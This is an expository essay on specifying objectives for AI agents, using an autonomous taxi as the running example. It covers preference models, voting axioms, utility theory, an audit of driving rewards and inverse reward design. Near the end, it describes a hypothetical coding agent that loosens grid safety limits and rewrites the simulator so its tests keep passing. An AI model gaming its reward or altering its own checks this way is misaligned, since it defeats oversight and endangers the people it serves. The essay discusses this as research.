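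If people judge by regret, systems that assume partial return learn a function that approximates the optimal advantage, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the rest. Using it as a reward does little harm if the fit is exact, since the highest possible total is 0 and only the best actions reach it. Errors in the fit can do harm, for example by rewarding a taxi for driving in circles. An advantage also depends on the environment in which people judged it. Driving on in the scene above has an advantage of −19, and a taxi would apply the same penalty in a city where that scene is almost perfectly safe.

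Later work tries to adjust either the model or the people. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between return and regret, which assumes that people understand where the behaviour they are watching will lead but not what the best behaviour would be. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and designing the questions so that the answers follow the engineer's chosen model. This is a sensible way to make the answers easier to interpret, but good agreement between the model and the answers is then partly a result of the training, so it is weaker evidence of how people would judge driving without it.

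### Several people, one score

Most data sets pool many people's answers. Suppose a passenger ranks the fast, quiet and cheap routes from earlier by speed, a resident ranks them by noise and an accountant ranks them by price. Majority voting then produces the same cycle as before: two out of three prefer fast to quiet, two prefer quiet to cheap, and two prefer cheap to fast. Under the Bradley–Terry model, matching each majority requires a score gap of ln 2. Score gaps around a cycle must add up to 0, but these add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, so no set of scores can match all three majorities. The best fit gives all three routes the same score. An engineer who looked only at the scores would think that nobody minded which route the taxi took, even though each person has a strict ranking.

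Even when majority preferences contain no cycle, the option that a majority prefers to every other may not get the highest fitted score. Suppose three of five people rank driving styles as brisk, moderate, slow, and the other two rank them as moderate, slow, brisk. A majority prefers brisk to each of the others. With complete data, however, the fitted scores are about 0.3 for moderate, 0 for brisk and −1.2 for slow, so moderate ranks first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that explains this. When every option can have its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the number of times people prefer an option to a rival, added up over all its rivals. Moderate has a count of 7, brisk 6 and slow 2.

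Moderate driving may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank brisk last. But whether a compromise should beat a majority favourite is an ethical question, and an engineer who fits the usual model is deciding it, although nobody asked them to.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave conditions under which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

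- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Then there are weights aᵢ and a constant b for which

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The third condition implies that the group's expected utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities. All of these expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the group's is a linear function of the members'. If the group must also prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

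The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Suppose a passenger's utilities are 0 for arriving on time, −1 for arriving late and −500 for a crash, and a pedestrian's are 0, 0 and −1 for the same outcomes. If the passenger has a weight of 1 and the pedestrian a weight of w, the taxi should brake when the chance of a crash exceeds 1/(500 + w). A weight of 500 makes the threshold one in 1,000, and a weight of 99,500 makes it one in 100,000. Because the two people's utilities have no common unit, their preferences don't determine which weight to use, so someone has to decide how a pedestrian's death compares with a passenger's delay.

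People dispute the premises too. The mother who would rather toss a coin than favour one child rejects independence for the group, even if each child's preferences satisfy it. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Two people may approve of the same plan only because they expect opposite things to happen, in which case it's unclear why the group should respect their agreement.

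Pooling reviewers' comparisons also gives each reviewer a weight, though nobody chooses these weights. A reviewer who answers twice as many questions has twice the influence on the fit, and when reviewers disagree, whom the company recruits may determine the outcome.

### Which voting axioms learned rewards break

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the response. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and so is each person's utility. They test two conditions from voting theory:

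- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, then A gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum of features can produce it, the reward produces it.

They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can violate both, and so can a fit using almost any other convex loss. In a small version of their construction, three reviewers compare every pair of four driving styles, whose speed and clearance from pedestrians are measured relative to style C. Two reviewers have a utility of speed plus twice the clearance. The third prefers slower styles and ignores clearance.

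| Style | Speed | Clearance | Utility for two reviewers | Utility for the third | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three reviewers prefer D to C, but the fit gives C the higher reward, with weights of about 0.33 for speed and 0.21 for clearance. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain this failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Because reviewers disagree about A and B, large weights would be heavily penalized, so the fit can use only a limited amount of weight. It uses that weight to order pairs that are far apart, where mistakes add more to the loss. Putting C and D in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

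An error of 0.001 can matter because an agent looks for high rewards well outside the styles that people compared. A style with a speed of −2 and a clearance of 2 has a fitted reward of −0.24, and all three reviewers would prefer it to style C.

Counting only the majority's answer on each pair restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only majority answers can guarantee Pareto optimality when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, therefore also uses the unanimous answers. It counts how many others each option beats by a majority, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest count. It ranks the four styles A, B, D, C, which satisfies both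 conditions.

The rule's guarantees cover only the ranking. Many different weights produce the ranking A, B, D, C, but B can be better than an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C under some of these weights and worse under others. A taxi that takes risks would therefore need more than this rule provides. The rule also gives the third reviewer very little influence, since the other two determine every majority.

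Real reward models are more flexible than weighted sums. If every option can have its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality when everyone compares every pair. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fit can still violate Pareto optimality when scores must come from a polynomial of any fixed degree, or from a small neural network of any fixed width of two or more. Their polynomial proof uses more options as the degree rises, so it doesn't establish how often a large model trained on ordinary data would fail. They also show that carefully chosen data can help. If the differences between compared options point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length, weighted sums satisfy Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, although majority consistency can still fail.

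Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to training based on written principles by treating each principle as a voter. A response that is less helpful and more toxic than another could then still earn a higher reward. Unanimity is more common among three principles than among thousands of people, so Pareto optimality constrains more comparisons between responses in this setting.

Other replies change the fitting method. In 2025, Procaccia and colleagues reweighted the Bradley–Terry loss so that near-copies of an option don't distort the result. Among the four styles, D nearly duplicates C, and removing D would change the fitted weights to 0.47 for speed and 0 for clearance. Also in 2025, Xiao and colleagues weighted the loss by majority answers and satisfied both of Ge and colleagues' conditions, but only when the reward's form is unrestricted.

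Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof and say it is easy to correct. Their method keeps the weighted sum but lets each option's reward deviate from it, and finds the smallest total deviation that satisfies the conditions. When majorities form a cycle, as with the three routes, no reward can respect them all, so the method drops enough majority preferences to break the cycle and keeps every unanimous one. The deviations exist only for options that people have already ranked, so the weighted sum alone determines the reward for a new option. On a data set of human deliberation, a version that also penalizes the weighted sum's errors had 16% fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry fit.

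## Defending a particular objective for a particular task

Whether a taxi's utility function comes from one engineer's judgement or from thousands of people's comparisons, the company has to defend its description of the outcomes, the formula that combines them and the numbers in the formula. It also has to check what the function implies in cases nobody considered when designing it, and plan for the function being partly wrong.

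### Choosing what to measure

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that a driving objective might have to cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside the vehicle. If one is left out, nothing in the objective makes the taxi account for it. For example, an objective that rewards progress and ignores the passenger may produce violent acceleration. Overlapping terms also cause trouble. An objective that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts the same damage to the taxi twice.

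An obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, can miss differences that matter to passengers. A service that always drops people halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and his co-authors would prefer the second service for their own commutes, and most passengers would probably agree.

The measures should also describe results, not ways of getting them. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a taxi from moving away from someone who is behaving erratically at the roadside. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on learned driving and found that 13 clearly used rewards or penalties for behaviour of this kind, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or overtaking. One team noticed that its racing car missed the best line round the track because the reward kept it in the middle. A correctly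 weighted fuel cost doesn't have this problem, because the designer wants the car to burn more fuel if that avoids a crash, whereas nobody wants to give up anything just to keep a car in the middle of the road.

### When attributes can be added

If outcomes have eight attributes with five levels each, there are 390,625 possible outcomes, too many for a designer to assess one by one. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave conditions under which a designer can assess each attribute separately and combine the results with a simple formula.

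Their main condition is utility independence. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the designer's preferences between lotteries over it don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, a designer might say that on a smooth ride, a guaranteed 6-minute delay is as good as an even chance of no delay or a 10-minute delay. If punctuality is utility independent of comfort, the two are also equally good on a rough ride.

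Take two attributes, punctuality x and comfort y, each utility independent of the other. Give the worst combination a utility of 0. Write f(x) for the utility of punctuality x with the worst comfort, and g(y) for the utility of comfort y with the worst punctuality. For any fixed comfort, the designer ranks lotteries over punctuality in the same way, so by the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the utilities at different comfort levels are positive affine transformations of each other. The same holds with the attributes swapped. This gives two expressions for the same utility:

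u(x, y) = g(y) + d(y)f(x) = f(x) + b(x)g(y).

Rearranging them gives

(d(y) − 1)/g(y) = (b(x) − 1)/f(x).

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal some constant c. Therefore

u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + c f(x)g(y).

If c is 0, the designer can add the two utilities. Otherwise the formula is multiplicative, because 1 + cu = (1 + cf)(1 + cg).

With three or more attributes, Keeney and Raiffa require every group of attributes to be utility independent of the rest. The utility is then either a weighted sum or has the form

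1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

Each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst. The requirement that the best outcome has a utility of 1 determines k. For eight attributes with five levels each, the designer must supply the eight constants kᵢ and three intermediate values for each attribute, or 32 answers in total.

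A weighted sum needs a stronger condition, additive independence. Only the separate probabilities for each attribute may matter, and not which levels occur together. A pair of coin tosses tests this:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First lottery | on time, smooth | late, rough |
| Second lottery | on time, rough | late, smooth |

Both lotteries give an even chance of being on time and an even chance of a smooth ride, so a weighted sum rates them equally. Under the general formula, the first lottery's expected utility exceeds the second's by half of cfg, where f and g take their highest values. So if a designer prefers one lottery to the other, that preference shows the sign of c.

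A taxi company might well prefer the second lottery, because a passenger whose trip was both late and rough may never come back. As an invented example, suppose standard gambles give utilities of 1 for an on-time, smooth trip, 0.7 for on time and rough, 0.6 for late and smooth, and 0 for late and rough. The first lottery then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.65. A smooth ride adds 0.6 to the utility of a late trip, but only 0.3 to that of an on-time trip.

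An engineer who ignored this and used a weighted sum in the same proportion, 7 to 6, would value a smooth ride at about 0.46 in both cases. That can change what the taxi does. Suppose gentle driving guarantees a smooth ride but gives only a 10% chance of being on time, while hard driving guarantees a rough ride and gives a 95% chance of being on time. Hard driving scores higher under the designer's own utilities, by 0.665 to 0.64, but gentle driving scores higher under the weighted sum, by 0.515 to 0.512.

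With only two levels of each attribute, some value of c fits whatever the preferences are, so testing utility independence requires finer levels, such as minutes of delay.

Additivity also fails for lateness and crashes, since after a crash it hardly matters whether the taxi would have been late. Suppose a safe punctual trip has utility 1000, a safe late one 999 and any crash 0. Then an even chance of a safe punctual trip or a late crash has expected utility 500, while an even chance of a safe late trip or a punctual crash has 499.5. Additivity would require the two to be equal. The failure is harmless here, because a sum would treat a late crash as 1,001 times as bad as a late arrival instead of 1,000 times, and no realistic decision depends on that difference. So a company that finds a violation still has to work out whether it matters.

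Most driving rewards in the literature are weighted sums. Knox and colleagues point out that a sum may be the wrong form, for example if success means both reaching the destination and not colliding with anything.

### Putting numbers on the trade-offs

The question "How much more important is safety than punctuality?" has no definite answer, because each constant kᵢ weighs the change from an attribute's worst level to its best. If the worst delay under consideration rises from ten minutes to an hour, the constant for punctuality should rise relative to the others, even though the designer's preferences haven't changed. A better question compares a specific change in one attribute with a specific change in another, preferably with probabilities included.

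Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the attributes in money, so that they share a unit and need no separate weights. For deaths, government agencies already use a "value of a statistical life", which converts small reductions in the risk of death into money. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million.

We can check the standard gambles from earlier sections by valuing a prevented death at $11.6 million. If a crash kills one person and has no other costs, accepting a one in a thousand chance of a crash to avoid being late means valuing punctuality at $11,600 a trip. The designer who gave that answer would probably revise it on seeing this figure. Accepting a one in 100,000 chance means valuing punctuality at $116 a trip. A company that thinks a late arrival costs about $20 should accept a chance of at most one in 580,000.

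Measuring outcomes in money still requires deciding whose interests count and by how much. Rich passengers will generally pay more than poor ones to avoid the same delay, so adding up what people would pay gives rich passengers' time more weight. Some consequences are also hard to convert into money. Breaking traffic laws can lead to fines, hours in court or prison, and Knox and his co-authors found no obvious exchange rate between them.

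### What published driving rewards imply

Once the function has numbers, the company can test it on cases with clear answers. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving rewards. They picked ten of their 19 papers for close study and wrote to the researchers to fill in missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward in three cases: the car drives well and then crashes halfway, it never leaves its parking place, or it arrives safely. The final column below shows how many successful trips are needed per crash for driving to be as good as staying parked.

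| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Arrivals needed per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 25 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 | none |
| Town, standard CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| Town, learning partly by imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none |
| Town, with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | none |
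| Town, following a computed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | none |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 | none |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | none |

(For the first crash, the paper prints −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, which matches the break-even point it reports.)

Seven of the nine rewards rank a drive that ends in a crash above leaving the car parked. In the reward for CARLA, a driving simulator, for example, the car earns 1 for each metre of progress. Knox and his co-authors report that it loses 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for leaving its lane completely. Almost all the reward lost in a crash therefore comes from the 500 metres the car doesn't go on to drive, and two trips that crash halfway earn about as much as one that arrives. For this reward to favour driving over staying parked only when fewer than one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, a crash would have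 to score about −100 million instead of +501.

The reward used with the motion planner is even stranger, because it penalizes a parked car at every step for not moving at the desired speed. A car that crashes on every trip scores 175, which is more than the roughly 124 scored by a car that completes 90% of trips and stays parked for the other 10%.

The other two rewards rank parking above a crash, but not by enough. Their trips are about 40 and 20 metres long, so 25 and 5 arrivals per crash amount to roughly one crash per kilometre and one per 110 metres. Even under the stricter of the two, a driver would be acceptable while crashing at 2,000 times the rate that Knox and his co-authors roughly estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

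These figures depend on assumptions about speeds, route lengths and time limits, and they leave out discounting. The racing game also shouldn't have to meet road-safety standards. But the crash scores are so far off that more careful assumptions would be unlikely to make them acceptable.

The rewards may still have worked well enough in training. All nine rank arriving above crashing, so an agent that can learn to arrive has a reason to avoid crashes. The wrong ranking matters when the best choice is not to drive, for example in an ice storm.

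Engineers also have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small, since an agent that drives badly at first may learn from a large penalty that it should never move. Knox and his co-authors reply that engineers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the company keeps the reward that defines its goal separate from the one that helps the agent learn. None of the eight closely studied papers that clearly added rewards to guide learning described this separation.

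All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error. They chose a weighted sum, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or the attributes until they liked the result. The final reward depends on the learning algorithm and on how long each agent trained, so it may produce different behavior if either changes. Adjusting the reward is reasonable when watching the taxi changes the designer's mind about what a good trip is, but much harder to defend when the aim is to make a particular algorithm look good.

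### From objectives to weights

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose replacing trial and error with a procedure that people without expertise in reinforcement learning could follow.

The designer starts by listing everything they want from the task. For each item, they ask why it matters, and keep asking until they reach things that matter in themselves. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways of saving time. The designer then finds something measurable for each of these fundamental objectives, such as seconds for time or dollars for cost. Some of these choices are debatable. Shi and Knox's example for collisions is peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but an emergency stop that prevents a collision also produces a spike in both.

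Next, the designer draws a diagram of which variables affect which, and looks for the cheapest set of measurements that covers every required variable. A variable is covered if the company measures it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. Suppose trip duration affects both the fare and the passenger's satisfaction, and jolts also affect satisfaction. Measuring duration or jolts costs 1 each, the fare costs 2 and satisfaction costs 5. Measuring duration and jolts covers all four variables at a cost of 2, compared with 7 for measuring the fare and satisfaction directly. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest cover is the same as finding the cheapest way to cut every path from a root cause to a required variable, which standard network-flow algorithms can do quickly.

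The objective is only as good as the diagram it is based on. If cabin temperature also affects satisfaction but the diagram omits it, the taxi will ignore it. Even with a complete diagram, a weighted sum of duration and jolts may not reproduce satisfaction, and it can't for the passengers who care more about comfort when they are late. This approach is also in some tension with the advice to reward results, because replacing a result with its causes works only while the causes keep having the same effects, which may not be true in another city.

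The last step finds the weights by asking the designer which of two invented trips, or series of trips, is better. If the reward is a weighted sum, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The procedure picks questions whose boundary passes near the centre of the remaining region, so that either answer removes a large part of it. For two attributes, this is close to repeated halving. Suppose a crash has a weight of 1 and a late arrival has a weight between 0 and 1. The designer might compare a year with one extra crash to a year with 1,000 extra late arrivals. Twenty such answers are enough to narrow the late-arrival weight to within a millionth.

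More generally, with n attributes the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the permitted error. Attributes can therefore differ greatly in importance without requiring many more questions. If a crash is 100,000 times worse than a late arrival, the weight on lateness must be accurate to about a millionth, but each halving of the error adds only about one question per attribute.

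Shi and Knox also guarantee that some set of weights fits every answer, because the procedure skips any question that earlier answers have settled. For the same reason, it can't reveal that the designer is inconsistent. One wrong answer also permanently rules out the right weights. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 answers is about 64%. The paper doesn't address mistaken answers and reports no experiments. To catch mistakes, a company using the procedure could repeat some questions and add a few whose answers the fitted weights already predict.

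The questions about series of trips also involve no chance. A designer may judge one certain crash to be as bad as 100,000 certain late arrivals, yet refuse a one in 100,000 risk of a crash to avoid being late once. Under a weighted sum the two answers have to agree, so asking about the risk as well is a good test of the formula.

### Deriving the function from a deeper one

Central banks offer a different kind of defence. For decades, economists who studied interest-rate policy assumed that a central bank should minimize a loss such as

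(π − π\*)² + λx².

Here π is inflation, π\* is the inflation target, and x is the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it would produce if prices adjusted freely. Squares kept the mathematics simple, and λ was chosen by judgement. Many studies gave the two terms equal weight.

In 1997 Julio Rotemberg and Michael Woodford derived a loss of this form from the welfare of households in a model economy. The households like consumption and dislike work, and firms change their prices only occasionally. During inflation, firms that have just raised their prices charge more than others for similar goods, so households buy too little from them and too much from the rest. The resulting waste grows roughly with the square of inflation. An output gap means people work more or less than is best for them. Small departures from the best amount of work barely affect welfare,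 so this loss grows roughly with the square of the gap.

In the basic version of the model, the inflation target is zero and

λ = κ/θ,

where κ now measures how strongly inflation responds to the output gap, and θ measures how readily households switch between goods. Woodford's later figures for the United States put λ at about 0.05, with inflation at an annual rate. The derivation therefore did more than supply a reason for the squares. It also suggested that equal weights had overstated the importance of the output gap by a factor of about 20.

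But the answer depends on the households' utility function, which the model assumes. The households in the basic model are effectively identical and share their income, so a recession in which everyone works 5% less counts the same as one in which 5% of people lose their jobs and the rest work as before. Someone who thinks the second is worse has to argue for different households or a different way of adding up their welfare. The derivation also relies on fluctuations being small, since the squares are only an approximation.

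The taxi company is in the same position when it derives a loss for its pedestrian forecasts from judgements about how bad a miss and a needless stop would be. The loss is well justified if those judgements are. This is progress, because people can discuss how bad a crash is more sensibly than they can discuss the curvature of a scoring rule. But at some point the company has to defend a judgement about what matters that it hasn't derived from anything else.

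### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Whatever method the company uses, its function will probably leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent allow for this by treating its reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't mention lava because she isn't expecting any. A robot that simply maximizes her reward may drive into lava.

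Their central assumption is that a designer tends to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w is the true reward, the probability of choosing a proxy is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward from following the proxy in training),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then turns the chosen proxy into probabilities for the possible true rewards.

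Suppose the proxy reward a company writes for its autonomous taxi doesn't mention flooded roads. The taxi assigns equal probability to two possible true rewards, one in which driving through a flood is worth 0 and one in which it is worth −100. If the training town never floods, the company would choose the same proxy under either true reward, so the omission isn't evidence about which is true, and the probabilities stay equal. When the taxi later meets a flooded shortcut that would save 2, the shortcut's expected value is 2 − 50 = −48, so the taxi goes around.

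Now suppose the training town did have a flooded shortcut, and the designer could have set the reward for floods to either 0 or −100. With a reward of 0, the taxi would have driven into the water, a net loss of 98 for a designer who minded floods. With β = 0.1, such a designer would still choose 0 with probability about 0.00006, compared with 0.55 for a designer who didn't mind. Because the designer chose 0 for a town with a flooded shortcut, the probability that floods are bad falls to about one in 10,000, and the taxi takes the shortcut.

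Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this reasoning with risk-averse planning, so that the agent avoids places where the possible true rewards differ. In small grid worlds, it did substantially better than an agent that optimized the reward as written. It also handled cases where two sensors agreed during training but disagreed later. The agent inferred that the designer's choice between the sensors gave no information about the true reward, and headed for a target that both sensors detected.

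This is a fair way to read the driving rewards in the audit. Engineers who adjust the weights until a car drives well in a simulator have shown that the reward works in that simulator. If the reward ranks a crash above a parked car, the tuning doesn't show that the engineers would too.

The method assumes that the agent knows what the training environment was like, which proxies the designer could have chosen and how the designer expected an agent to respond to them. The agent also needs a set of possible true rewards and a prior over them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true rewards needn't come from the same set as the proxies, so the designer can want things they had no way to write down. But if none of the rewards the agent considers accounts for harm from floods, it will ignore floods just as a literal agent would. An agent that considers too many possible rewards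 may find nearly every unfamiliar street too risky.

An agent can learn more from several rewards than from one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method treats them as evidence about a single true reward. A taxi designer could write one reward for dry streets and another for snow without having to find one set of weights that works in both. To use any of these methods, the company would have to record each reward and the conditions in which it was chosen.

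### How much a proxy has to say

In the argument mentioned earlier, Marklund and colleagues hold that a designer would need too many bits to fix a sufficiently capable agent's objective by adding whatever is missing, which is the approach the lava example suggests. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. Most outages happen when sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then rewrites the simulator to keep passing the simulations. The company could forbid both changes, but the agent would have other ways to earn the reward unsafely.

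Performance counts here as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which is above the performance that results from competently pursuing an arbitrary goal and below that of an uninformed policy. An uninformed policy takes no account of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with random settings falls over and lies there.

Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold on average:

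bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v).

Here v is the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. D(V, v) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much a coin with probability V of heads differs from one with probability v. The number p describes how reliably the agent can bring about one particular outcome. In each environment that might be real, an agent that knows the environment could produce a given outcome with some highest probability. Averaging these probabilities over the environments gives one value for each outcome, and p is the largest of these values.

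With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no outcome has an average above one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, the equivalent of answers to 4 million yes-or-no questions. Roughly, the proxy has to specify a good outcome and then enough alternatives for the agent to find one it can reach.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that it is bad to hit one pedestrian gives no information about hitting another. That is plainly false for people's preferences. A second version puts outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound then depends on how reliably the agent can reach a group. For the coding agent, Marklund and his co-authors argue that this may not help much, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible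 together.

For the taxi, it helps a great deal. If every trip belongs to one of three groups (on time, late or crash), a competent taxi can nearly always arrive late. So p is close to 1, and with the same V and v the bound falls to about 4 bits. The theorem is then no obstacle to specifying a safe objective, unless trips in the same group differ in ways that matter and that the taxi can exploit.

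Both versions also assume that what the designer wants is independent of what the agent can achieve. The bound is a minimum, so a proxy with more bits than the bound may still be unsafe.

A third theorem concerns weaker optimization, in which the agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However few bits are available, some proxy and some positive λ do better than those policies, provided that the policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy equal to the scaled-down true reward plus random noise. The theorem doesn't show that a company's existing proxy would work, or how to find a safe λ for it, but it does support the familiar precaution of keeping a system close to behaviour that people already understand.

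These results don't cover an objective that judges the agent's actions directly, such as how closely its driving matches a good human driver's. They also don't cover an agent that keeps asking questions and revising its objective as it works, which Marklund and his co-authors consider a promising alternative. And they leave open what happens when a company trains a system on a fixed reward for a limited time and then freezes it, as it probably would with a taxi. Once on the road, the taxi drives the way it learned to in training and may not be maximizing anything, so the company needs evidence about how it drives as well as a defence of the reward.
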